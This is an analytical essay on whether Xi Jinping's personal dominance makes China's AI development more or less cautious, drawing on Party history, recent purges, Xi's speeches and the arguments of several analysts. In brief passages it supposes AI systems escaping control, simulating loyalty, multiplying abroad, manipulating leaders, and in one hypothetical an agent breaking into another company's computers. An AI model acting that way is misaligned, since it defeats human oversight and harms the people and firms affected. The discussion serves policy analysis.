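# Whether Concentrated Power in China Would Make Its Development of Advanced AI More or Less Cautious

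## Xi Jinping's consolidation of power, and what caution about AI means

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since November 2012. He is the Party's general secretary and the country's president, and he chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. He holds more personal power than any Chinese leader since Mao Zedong, who died in 1976. During his tenure, China has become one of the two leading builders of artificial intelligence (AI), and its companies train models that trail the best American ones by some months.

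Analysts disagree about how these two developments affect each other. Some expect a leader with so much authority, and so much to lose, to keep a dangerous technology in check. Others expect a leader whom nobody dares to contradict to miss warnings and take bigger risks. Still others think the leader matters little, because rivalry with the United States and the need for growth would push any Chinese leadership in the same direction. Part of the disagreement arises because people use both "concentrated power" and "caution" to mean several different things.

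The Communist Party holds political power in China. Every five years a Party Congress elects a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee elects the Politburo, which had 24 members in 2022. Seven of them sit on the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leadership group. The premier heads the State Council, the cabinet that runs the ministries.

### Authoritarian rule, centralisation and personalisation

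Authoritarian rule, centralisation and personalisation can occur separately, although they are easy to confuse in China, which has all three today. Under authoritarian rule, citizens cannot vote their rulers out or freely organise against them. Centralisation moves decisions from provinces, ministries and firms to the top of the Party. Personalisation, which political scientists also call personalism, moves power from a ruling group to one leader, whom colleagues can no longer check or remove.

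China under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, was authoritarian but not very centralised or personal. Hu let senior Party figures run their own policy areas and build their own networks of clients, as the political scientist Susan Shirk describes in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018). *The reshaping of the Chinese party-state under Xi Jinping's rule* (Kou, 2024) describes the general secretary of that period as a consensus-builder whose vote counted the same as any other leader's when they disagreed. Jiang Zemin, who led the Party before Hu, faced the same constraint. In 1997 he tried to set up a national security committee on the American model, but his fellow leaders objected and he settled for a lesser body. Xi created a National Security Commission in 2013, a year after taking office.

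A country can centralise power without being a dictatorship or being ruled by one person. France, a democracy, long ran its schools and police from Paris. China moved a large share of tax revenue from the provinces to the central government in 1994, when its leadership was still collective.

Mao is the clearest Chinese case of personal power without centralisation. During the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous industrial and farming drive that began in 1958, he dominated his colleagues while handing most centrally run factories to the provinces. He also distrusted officials and used mass campaigns to bypass them. The Diplomat's *The Power – and Limits – of Xi Jinping* contrasts this with Xi's reliance on the bureaucracy. Even democracies have personal parties. Silvio Berlusconi founded Forza Italia, and his colleagues had no practical way to take it from him.

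Since 2012, power in China has become both more centralised and more personalised, and "consolidation" is a convenient word for the two together. Kou distinguishes both from a third trend, the tightening of state control over society. The distinction is useful here because a committee can censor and police as hard as a single ruler can.

### From collective leadership to the 2022 Congress

Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, blamed Mao's disasters on a system that let one man decide. As Shirk recounts, Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age, and moved much of the daily work of government from the Party to the State Council. As a result, leaders retired on schedule, which is rare in a communist state. Jiang gave up the Party leadership in 2002 and Hu in 2012.

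No written rule set a term limit or retirement age for the general secretary. The limits were customs, and earlier leaders had already bent them to remove rivals. Xi also took office with some licence to bend them further. According to The Diplomat, many Party elders thought the Hu years chaotic and corrupt, and wanted a stronger leader. On this account, the elders agreed to centralise power, but it also became concentrated in Xi personally.

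Xi began with personnel, through an anti-corruption campaign that by Kou's count brought down 392 senior officials and officers between December 2012 and May 2021. They included a retired member of the Standing Committee and one of the two youngest members of the Politburo, a likely future leader. Both cases broke an understanding that had protected people at that rank. The campaign removed rivals, but it cannot have been only a purge, because corruption was widespread.

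Xi also changed where decisions are made. He expanded the Party's "leading small groups", committees that coordinate several ministries, and chaired many of them. One, founded in February 2014, deals with cyberspace. In March 2018 it and three others became commissions, with authority to issue orders to government agencies. Central commissions for technology and for finance followed in 2023. Under Jiang and Hu, the premier had handled most day-to-day economic policy. Wen's *The Personalist Republic of China* describes the premier under Xi as an administrative associate, no longer a partner in governing.

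Censorship shows how power can become more centralised and more personal at the same time. It was once divided among agencies, and Shirk notes that agile journalists could exploit the gaps between them. The Party then centralised much of that work in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which now also regulates most public AI services. It also made that power more personal by placing the CAC under the group that Xi chairs.

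The Party also reinforced Xi's power through ritual and doctrine. In October 2016 it named him the "core" of its leadership. A year later it wrote "Xi Jinping Thought" into its charter, and the Politburo adopted rules requiring its members to submit a written account of their performance each year to Xi, as general secretary.

Party leaders did not choose a successor to Xi at the Party Congress of October 2017. Both Hu and Xi had been picked for the top job at least five years in advance, and having an heir had given others in the elite someone to look to. Shirk argues that dealings among a retired leader, a serving leader and an heir had helped restrain whoever was in office. By 2017 Jiang was 91, Hu kept out of the way and there was no heir, so that restraint was gone.

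In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. The post is largely ceremonial, and Xi's real power lies in his Party and military offices. But of the three top posts, only the presidency had ever had a formal term limit, so abolishing the limit showed the elite that Xi meant to stay.

At the Congress of October 2022, Xi took a third term as general secretary, and by Kou's account all four newcomers to the Standing Committee had strong ties to him. The premier, Li Keqiang, and another member, Wang Yang, retired at 67, a year before the customary retirement age. Both had risen through the Communist Youth League, the base of Hu's faction. Five years earlier, Shirk had counted two members of the Standing Committee with links to Jiang's camp and two with links to Hu, and had noted that Xi kept to the retirement age even though it meant losing a close ally.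 By 2022, the balance between factions that had survived Xi's first term was gone.

### Late 2026: purges and no heir

The next Congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. Most observers expect him to take a fourth term, according to *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press report on the Central Committee's October 2026 meeting. At that meeting, the Committee adopted a resolution on Party discipline and again called for its own "centralized, unified leadership" (Xinhua, *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance*, 2026).

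Falling attendance at Central Committee meetings gives some sense of how much the elite has thinned out. The committee started in 2022 with 205 full members and 171 nonvoting alternates. In October 2025, 168 full members and 147 alternates attended, the lowest turnout since Mao according to a scholar cited in Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum*. A year later, the numbers were 162 and 117, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Purges explain a good part of the decline, though members also die, fall ill or move up from alternate to full membership. The purges have reached the armed forces, whose top commission is down to Xi and one general.

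The purges have continued. On 24 November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai, for "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws", according to Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026). Chen is the fourth sitting Politburo member to be targeted in the current round, according to an analyst quoted in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026). The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026) noted that the Shanghai post has traditionally led to the top leadership and that observers had seen Chen as a possible member of the next Standing Committee.

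Xi has still not named an heir, and past successions give him reasons not to. Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma* describes how Mao turned on one designated successor, the next died in a plane crash while fleeing after his son plotted to kill Mao, and Deng purged his first two protégés. An heir would hold power that Xi could not fully control. Without one, nobody else in the leadership has the independent standing to disagree with him.

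### Where Xi's power runs out

Some scholars think that outsiders exaggerate Xi's consolidation of power. The Party has about a hundred million members, and an order from the top passes through many officials. The Diplomat calls the result "fragmented authoritarianism", in which local governments, ministries and state companies bend central policy towards their own interests. Officials can also put on a show of effort in areas that the leader cares about, such as the environment, without achieving much. One of the article's examples is the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of building infrastructure abroad. State companies used its slogan and took its money, but often ran projects to suit themselves.

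Provincial leaders can also influence central leaders. Leaders of Yunnan, a province bordering Myanmar, wanted a pipeline, so for years they promoted the idea that an American blockade of the Strait of Malacca could cripple China's economy. They recruited professors, military figures and a state oil company to the cause, and central leaders took up the idea. But the first leader they persuaded was Hu, in 2003, so this example is weaker evidence about Xi.

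Better evidence comes from a speech by Xi that a Party journal published in October 2026. He conceded that officials apply some directives wrongly or not at all, and complained of people who proclaim their loyalty and then do as they like. Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, covers the speech and also reports that the discipline authorities punished 680,000 people between January and September. A leader whose officials reliably followed orders would not need to punish so many. But a leader also has a reason to exaggerate disobedience, since it justifies the next disciplinary campaign.

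These limits mostly concern whether others carry out Xi's decisions, and are not evidence that anyone can overrule or remove him. Personalisation in China can therefore be close to complete while centralisation is well short of it. For AI, this means that one person may be able to order a halt to a dangerous project but still have trouble making sure that every laboratory and city obeys.

No one can be very sure about the inner workings of this system. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* (2017) complained that accounts of Xi's triumphs or setbacks rest on years of tea-leaf reading and project a false certainty. Xi looked unassailable in October 2022, but within months, after street protests and the sudden end of his "zero-COVID" policy, some observers wondered whether he was losing his grip. Rumours of his decline returned in 2025, but *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu,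 Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found no visible sign that his authority had meaningfully eroded. The formal facts, such as who holds which post and who chairs which commission, are solid, but claims about what Xi knows or what his colleagues privately think deserve much less confidence.

### Who makes AI policy

No single office runs Chinese AI. The following table lists the main participants. Much of it draws on Johnson's 2025 article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

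| Participant | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Xi and the Politburo | Set priorities, partly through "study sessions", at which the Politburo meets to discuss a subject and Xi gives a speech. AI was the subject in October 2018 and April 2025. |
| Party commissions | Steer the ministries on cyberspace, national security and technology. |
| State Council | Issues national plans, including the 2017 AI development plan and the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy. |
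| CAC | Regulates online content and most public AI services, including chatbots. |
| Science, industry and planning bodies | The Ministry of Science and Technology backs research institutes, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes AI in manufacturing, and the National Development and Reform Commission plans investment. |
| Security ministries | The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and uses AI for surveillance. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. |
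| Provinces and cities | Pay for laboratories, computing power and competitions, and try out policies. |
| Firms | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others build the models and decide much about how and when to release them. |

Xi's involvement is visible but intermittent. Johnson treats the two study sessions, held nearly seven years apart, as Xi's major interventions. Xi has taken a more public role lately. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that he announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in person in July 2026. Between these interventions, other people do most of the work of turning a general direction into rules, budgets and products.

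Johnson sees an increasingly centralised planning system, and the national targets that now run to 2035 support that view, as does the steady creation of new central bodies. The latest, the China National Data Group, opened in October 2026 to speed up the use of data and support AI, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Yet Johnson's own chronology also gives local governments a large role. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 that treated AGI as an achievable goal. Anhui province offered subsidies to winning projects that settled there. Shanghai, then under Chen Jining, set out its own list of AGI subfields in April 2025. The State Council's "AI+" plan came after all of these. Local governments tested ideas that the central government then adopted, much as they have in other areas of Chinese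 policy.

### Kinds of caution

A government can be careful about AI for quite different reasons, and it helps to ask who or what the care protects.

- **Political caution** is care to prevent AI from threatening the Party's rule, for example through what chatbots say.
- **Caution about people** is care to avoid harming those on whom officials or companies use AI, for example by detaining someone because a system wrongly flagged them.
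- **Caution about catastrophe** is care to prevent large accidents, grave misuse (such as help with a biological weapon) and loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system.

The pace of AI development should be measured separately from caution. A country that lacks chips or money may advance slowly while taking no care over the systems it builds, and one that moves fast may still test each model thoroughly before release. Speed still affects risk, because faster development leaves less time to find and fix problems.

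The Chinese state is strict about what public chatbots say but permissive about the open release of models. A company that offers a public chatbot in China has to keep the chatbot's answers within the Party's political limits. Yet in 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run or alter. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, a long article in the state-run Global Times, present K3 as a national achievement and the largest open model in the world. The CAC can order a chatbot service to change or close, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards.

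That evidence suggests China is very cautious about political risks and less cautious about catastrophic ones, though the second judgement is less certain. Openly releasing a model is a serious lapse only if the model could help someone cause mass harm. Judging K3's release therefore requires knowing what the model can do and what testing preceded its release, and its size alone doesn't establish either.

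### The right comparison

To judge whether Xi's dominance makes China more or less cautious about AI, the country should be compared with the same one-party state under a more collective leadership, where colleagues could outvote the general secretary and, if necessary, replace him. A comparison with a democratic China or the United States would not show the effect of Xi's power, because both differ from today's China in too many other ways, including their courts, free press and elections.

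This choice rules out some arguments. Chatbot censorship, for instance, does not by itself show an effect of personal rule, because the Party also censored the internet under Hu, and a collective leadership would very probably censor AI. The collective system was not especially prudent either. Kou associates it with new rules for sharing power, but also with rampant corruption and leaders who bought one another's support with public money. A Politburo of rivals might restrain a reckless general secretary, but it might equally let each faction protect its favoured companies from regulation.

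Nobody can observe how a less concentrated Chinese leadership would have handled advanced AI. Hu left office in 2012, long before any model could hold a useful conversation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, one month after the Congress that gave Xi his third term. China's whole experience of capable general-purpose AI therefore falls within the period of Xi's greatest power, which is also a period of intense technological rivalry with the United States. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The available evidence is indirect: how personal dictators elsewhere have handled risk, how the Chinese system has dealt with other dangers before and after Xi consolidated power, and which officials and firms made particular decisions about AI, and why.

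## The case that concentrated power makes China more cautious

People who expect concentrated power to make China careful with AI mostly argue that caution is in the ruler's own interest. A ruler who tolerates no rivals should not want to build an AI that could threaten his power, and Xi has said publicly that AI must stay under human control. He also has unusual freedom to halt an industry, make an agreement or, in principle, merge competing laboratories. Some of this argument depends on Xi's personal dominance, but much of it would hold for any leadership of a one-party state.

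### The fear of an AI that nobody controls

The best-known version of the argument comes from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that competing to build AGI is a "suicide race", since researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. If so, nobody gains by building it first, because the system would take power from the government that sponsored it.

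Chinese leaders should therefore forbid uncontrollable AGI at home for their own sake, without waiting for a treaty. Tegmark has written that the Communist Party has no interest in letting a Chinese company disempower it. He told CNBC, in an interview that Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* reprints, that this would be true "even if the U.S. didn't exist". If China and the United States each banned such systems, they would share an interest in making other countries do the same.

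To support this, Tegmark says that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, met senior Chinese officials in early 2023 and warned them that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would end up running China instead of the Party. By Tegmark's account, some of the officials had never thought about this, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

Musk has confirmed the first half of the story. Butts's *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* dates the warning to a visit in May 2023, and Futurism's *Wake Up Sheeple* reports Musk's impression that the warning "did resonate".

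The second half of the story does not fit the dates. *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that Chinese companies have had to give the government details of their recommendation algorithms since 2022. The CAC published its draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI in April 2023, before Musk's visit. Regulators then relaxed the rules in the final version, published in July, weeks after his warning. The draft had required all training data to comply with the Party's information controls, but the final version applied those controls only to output that the general public could see. China's foreign ministry did not comment on the story. At most, the story suggests that some officials took the idea seriously when a prominent foreign investor raised it.

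Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, gives authoritarian rulers a further reason to worry about AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that the threats and rewards states use to keep people obedient do not work on an autonomous AI agent. The police cannot jail the agent or frighten it into a confession. It can move abroad or multiply quickly, and any loyalty it shows to the Party is only simulated. A state that relies heavily on its security apparatus therefore loses more than most when coercion stops working. Veitch adds that AI could put many people out of work, which would leave the state with more disaffected citizens to manage.

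This argument is weaker than it seems. Engineers control software by training it, limiting what it can reach, monitoring it and switching it off. These methods are imperfect, but they do not depend on the software fearing punishment. Veitch also describes a danger but does not predict that rulers will avoid it, and expects competition for growth to draw authoritarian states in regardless.

Neither argument depends on one-man rule. Tegmark applies the same reasoning to the American government, and a Politburo of equals would be no keener than Xi to hand power to a machine. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives a reason more specific to one-man rule. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he points out that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it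 would have fewer people to win over, and fewest where nobody can overrule the leader. Xi therefore has more to fear from such a system than Hu did. But if Xi fails to see the danger, China is less safe than it would be under a committee, because the AI would have fewer people to win over.

Several China specialists accept that the Party fears losing control but doubt that this will hold it back. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. The Party once saw the internet as a threat to its existence, then brought it under control by censoring it and keeping a firm grip on the largest internet companies. Schaefer expects China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what the technology may do at home. Current policy looks much like this. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes tough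 rules for chatbots alongside the hope that Chinese models will stay competitive. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* describes a dilemma for the Party, since safety measures could impede the progress it wants.

The disagreement is about whether Chinese leaders think people can control AGI. Fear of AGI gives them a reason to stop if they share Tegmark's pessimism, but a reason to build it under close supervision if they trust their engineers and regulators to manage it. Their success in controlling the internet probably encourages that trust, although it may mislead them. Censors controlled the internet by pressuring people and companies, and Veitch is right that an AI agent would not respond to that kind of pressure.

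### What Xi has said

Xi's warnings about AI have become more specific since 2018. At the Politburo's study session that October, he called for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that Chinese officials use "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.

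In April 2025 Xi repeated the phrase, called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, say in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* that the leadership had never used that word about AI risks before. They add that the official summary included a whole paragraph on safety, while such documents usually include only a sentence or two.

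The choice of experts is also some evidence of Xi's views. Party staff spend months preparing these sessions and pick lecturers to match the leader's priorities, according to an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. The 2025 lecturer, Zheng Nanning, has warned that technology has at times caused disasters for humanity.

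But the 2025 summary was vague about what might go wrong. Helen Toner of Georgetown University pointed out in the same DigiChina forum that it mentioned neither large language models nor AGI, and that the recent advances had not come from Zheng's field, computer vision. Xi also used the session to urge the country to use AI to speed up breakthroughs "in every field", according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, a translation by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society summed up the leadership's attitude as "game on for AI supremacy".

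Xi's language grew more vivid in January 2026. The Star reports that he compared AI to the steam engine and electricity in a speech to officials from across the country, and warned that it must not "spiral out of control". This was apparently his 20 January speech at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. Ten days later, the Politburo held a study session on future industries. In the official summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi calls on China to seize the high ground in technology. The summary's only instruction to officials about danger is to "guard against related risks".

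In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi also publicly referred to "loss of control" over AI itself. Arcesati counts this as his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, because she reads the January warning as being about future technologies in general. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he sees dangers in how models work as well as in how people use them. According to Xinhua's official summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he insisted that AI must always be under human control and encouraged open source, the approach Moonshot took with Kimi K3.

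In November 2026, Xi's emphasis changed with his audience. On the 18th, he presented AI to business leaders in Shenzhen as a source of growth and offered China as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" for robots, self-driving cars and delivery drones (Xi, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day, when he met President Donald Trump in the same city, he called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

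A sceptic can reply that China gives up little by making such appeals, because shared limits would bind the leading country most and give the one behind a chance to catch up. The Shanghai speech does partly serve China's own interests. In the same passage as his call for human control, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that fits American limits on chip exports.

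The timing of Xi's warnings counts partly against this reply. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, recalls that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged. They began to talk about it more as the models approached the frontier. If the talk were only a way to slow the leader, officials should have talked about safety most when China was furthest behind. But Lu suggests another motive, which is that a country that wants to sell AI abroad and help write the world's rules has to sound responsible. Because China still trails, its leaders' willingness to give up a lead for the sake of safety has not been tested.

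These speeches are better evidence of Xi's views than of the effects of concentrated power. Hu started the study sessions, and a collective leadership could have issued the same warnings. Xi's dominance matters mainly because it gives officials more reason to act on his words. ChinaTalk gives the example of a 2021 ministry document on blockchain that quoted remarks from a 2019 session. But his calls for speed carry the same authority as his calls for care, and officials can measure new factories or models much more easily than accidents that did not happen. According to Lu, China still placed only modest requirements on the underlying models as of July 2026.

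### The power to stop

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The United States has many, including both houses of Congress and the president. China had several under Hu and has few under Xi, so Xi should be able to act faster when he sees a danger.

The usual example is Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant's public share sale days before it was due, then forced the company to restructure (The Diplomat, *Is China Waking Up to the Dangers of AI*, 2024). They could presumably stop a dangerous AI project in the same way. Of all the arguments for caution, this one depends most on Xi holding power personally. Under Hu, a company with a protector in the Standing Committee had some hope of escaping such an order, but no protector can overrule Xi.

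Ant was an easy target, though. Regulators could block one company's share sale with a single decision, whereas an order to stop work on AI would have to reach many companies and cities. The authorities also moved against Ant because it had grown too powerful. This shows that they are politically cautious and will act against a rival centre of power, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a loyal company with an unsafe model.

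Self-driving cars are a closer match. Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain autonomous systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production. In March of that year, three university students died in a Xiaomi car that was using its assisted-driving mode, and regulators then slowed the approvals, The Star reports. The authorities put safety ahead of an industry they wanted to promote. But they acted only after people had died, and slowing approvals is an ordinary regulatory decision that doesn't require a supreme leader.

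Xi's freedom to act should also make international agreements easier, and he and Trump reached several in 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that formal talks would follow by November. When the two leaders met again in November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

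These agreements are weak evidence about the effect of concentrated power. Many people and institutions in the US can block policy, but Trump reached the same understandings just as quickly as Xi because informal promises need no vote in Congress. Concentrated power would give Xi an advantage with a binding treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve. The military promise is also loose, since neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

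A larger difficulty is that a leader who can stop an industry without asking anyone can also speed it up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020, gave way in late 2022 to looser rules meant to revive growth. Policy can change quickly in either direction when few people or institutions can block it. This also makes Xi's promises to other governments less credible, because nobody in China can hold him to them.

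### One project instead of many

Competition between laboratories can make all of them less careful. Suppose two companies each want to spend three months testing a new model. Each fears that the other will release first and take the customers, so both cut their tests short, even though both would prefer that both finish them. A single national project would have no domestic rival. On this argument, a leader strong enough to merge China's laboratories could remove one of the main reasons to rush.

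Such a project would need centralised control more than one leader's personal power. The United States, a democracy, built the first atomic bombs through a single state programme, the Manhattan Project. Xi's personal power would mainly help overcome resistance to the merger, since Alibaba, ByteDance and their allies in government would be reluctant to give up the companies' researchers and chips.

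A merger would leave the race with the United States in place and might make it worse. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress proposed an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, objected that this would be a suicide race. He had already argued in *The Hopium Wars* that if the West rushes to build AGI, China will too, and both will neglect safety. Similarly, Washington would probably see a Chinese national project as a bid for AGI and speed up its own work. A single project would also make the country's safety depend on one group of managers, with no other Chinese laboratory to notice a flaw they missed.

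So far, Xi has not chosen this course. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, observed in DigiChina's 2025 forum that Beijing had worked to improve access to computing power and data nationwide instead of backing handpicked companies to build AGI, and that DeepSeek's success had not changed this approach. ChinaTalk found some signs of national mobilisation in the plans to coordinate computing power, but no single technological goal. At the Politburo session of 30 January 2026, Xi said that companies must play the leading role in future industries. That leaves China's laboratories racing one another as well as American ones.

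## The case that concentrated power makes China less cautious

Drexel and Kelley (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of AI accidents is greater in China than anywhere else. They draw a parallel with the Soviet nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986. The superpowers had spent decades worrying about each other's missiles, but the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War began with a flawed reactor and careless operators at a power station. Drexel and Kelley fear that rivalry over AI will likewise distract governments from accidents.

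The accidents that Drexel and Kelley describe do not require a superintelligence. Trading programs could crash a market, as they did in 2010, when they briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of share value. An AI-powered cyberattack could spread far beyond its target, or an AI system could help create a new pathogen. Drexel and Kelley give several reasons to expect China to handle such dangers badly. Most concern authoritarian rule, and the arguments about Xi himself come from other writers.

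### Forgotten disasters and the urge to catch up

In the United States, a serious accident usually leads to public anger and then new rules. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, state legislators were working on safety rules within months. Drexel and Kelley argue that in China, censors cut short coverage of such accidents and officials falsify death tolls, so citizens can rarely demand change and companies can neglect safety. When two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage.

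Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia", and they use it to explain a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, against 35% of Americans. The survey does not show that censorship caused the difference. People who saw China escape poverty while rapidly adopting new technology have good reason to be optimistic, and Drexel and Kelley mention this history as another likely cause.

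They also argue that a country trying to catch up takes more risks than the leader. China rushed into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s, and in 1996 one of its rockets crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. China now aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But any Chinese leadership that trailed the United States would feel this pressure, however concentrated its power. The pressure may also be weaker than talk of a race suggests. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes China's strong incentives to cut costs and make its own chips, and neither aim requires gambling on the most dangerous systems.

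### From a local failure to a national crisis

Drexel and Kelley's most detailed argument is about officials who hide bad news. A small failure can grow into a national crisis in five steps:

1. Something goes wrong in one place, at a stage when fixing it would be fairly cheap.
2. The officials responsible decide whether to report it. A report could end their careers, while silence costs them nothing if the problem goes away.
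3. Their superiors hear nothing and carry on, and other places repeat the mistake. Journalists and doctors who try to raise the alarm risk harassment or detention.
4. The problem becomes too big to hide. The central government steps in late, and now has its own reason to play the matter down.
5. Censors limit public discussion, and the next project starts with the same bad habits.

In the 1990s, at least a million people in China caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Despite frequent early reports of the danger, local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were later promoted. The authorities also concealed the outbreak of the lung disease SARS for about four months from late 2002. SARS infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The government then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, yet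 Drexel and Kelley see the same pattern in its early handling of COVID-19.

With AI, the same steps could take much less time. Suppose a laboratory's AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test. The managers could warn other laboratories that use similar models, but they would have to admit the failure to the city government that funds them. If they keep quiet, another laboratory may run the same test the following week. American companies also have commercial reasons to hide such incidents, but an American employee or journalist has a better chance of exposing them. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), Kelley said that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection.

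### What one-man rule adds

None of these steps requires a dominant leader. The arguments about Xi's personal power come largely from *Xi's Gamble*, a 2021 essay by the China scholar Jude Blanchette.

Blanchette worries most that nobody can make Xi change course, and that "no one dares tell him otherwise" when he is wrong. Xi also expects officials to show personal loyalty and ideological orthodoxy, which Blanchette thinks makes the government less competent and less flexible. This would badly hurt AI regulation, which needs people who understand the technology and will tell the leadership when a celebrated Chinese model is unsafe.

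Xi has changed course on technology companies and zero-COVID since Blanchette wrote. So one-man rule allows mistakes to be corrected, but only after the ruler changes his mind. The technology crackdown lasted about two years, and a delay that long could be very harmful with a dangerous AI system.

Xi's age gives him a reason to hurry. Blanchette argues that Xi sees a window of ten to 15 years in which China can exploit new technology and Western decline before its ageing population and slowing economy hold it back. Xi will be 82 in 2035, and he seems to want to settle many issues for good while he is in charge. AI is central to these plans, since Xi hopes that automation will make up for a shrinking workforce. A ruler without an heir has less reason than a committee whose members retire on schedule to trust that successors will finish his work, so he has more to lose from a pause for safety.

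Blanchette's account gives some reasons to doubt that concentrated power explains Xi's boldness. Any leader who took power in 2012 would have faced China's demographic and economic problems, and Blanchette accepts that another leader might have been just as bold. He also contrasts Xi's impatience with Mao, who told President Richard Nixon that China could wait 100 years for Taiwan. Mao dominated his colleagues at least as much as Xi does, but he was patient about Taiwan, though disastrously impatient about steel. Personal power lets a ruler's temperament shape policy, but it doesn't determine that temperament.

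The security services are another source of haste. In 2014 Xi introduced a much broader definition of national security, and Blanchette describes officials in quiet, low-crime areas who now warn of terrorism and "Christian infiltration". Officials under pressure to find threats will want tools that find them. According to Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), the Chinese state is by far the biggest customer for AI tools of surveillance and control, and it largely decides what developers build next. The police have little reason to wait for a more accurate system when the people they wrongly flag, in Xinjiang for example, can hardly complain. This is a good argument that China will lack caution about harming individuals, but a much weaker argument that it will lack caution about catastrophe, because a security service that cares little about false accusations may still care a great deal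 about an AI that could escape its control.

### Disasters that happened before Xi

At least six of the Chinese disasters in Drexel and Kelley's essay happened under Jiang or Hu, when the leadership was more collective. The blood scandal and the 1996 rocket crash happened under Jiang, and the SARS cover-up began as he was handing over to Hu. The toxic toothpaste in 2007, the poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the Wenzhou collision came under Hu. Chernobyl is also a weak example of one-man rule, since the Soviet Union in 1986 had a Politburo whose members could and did remove leaders.

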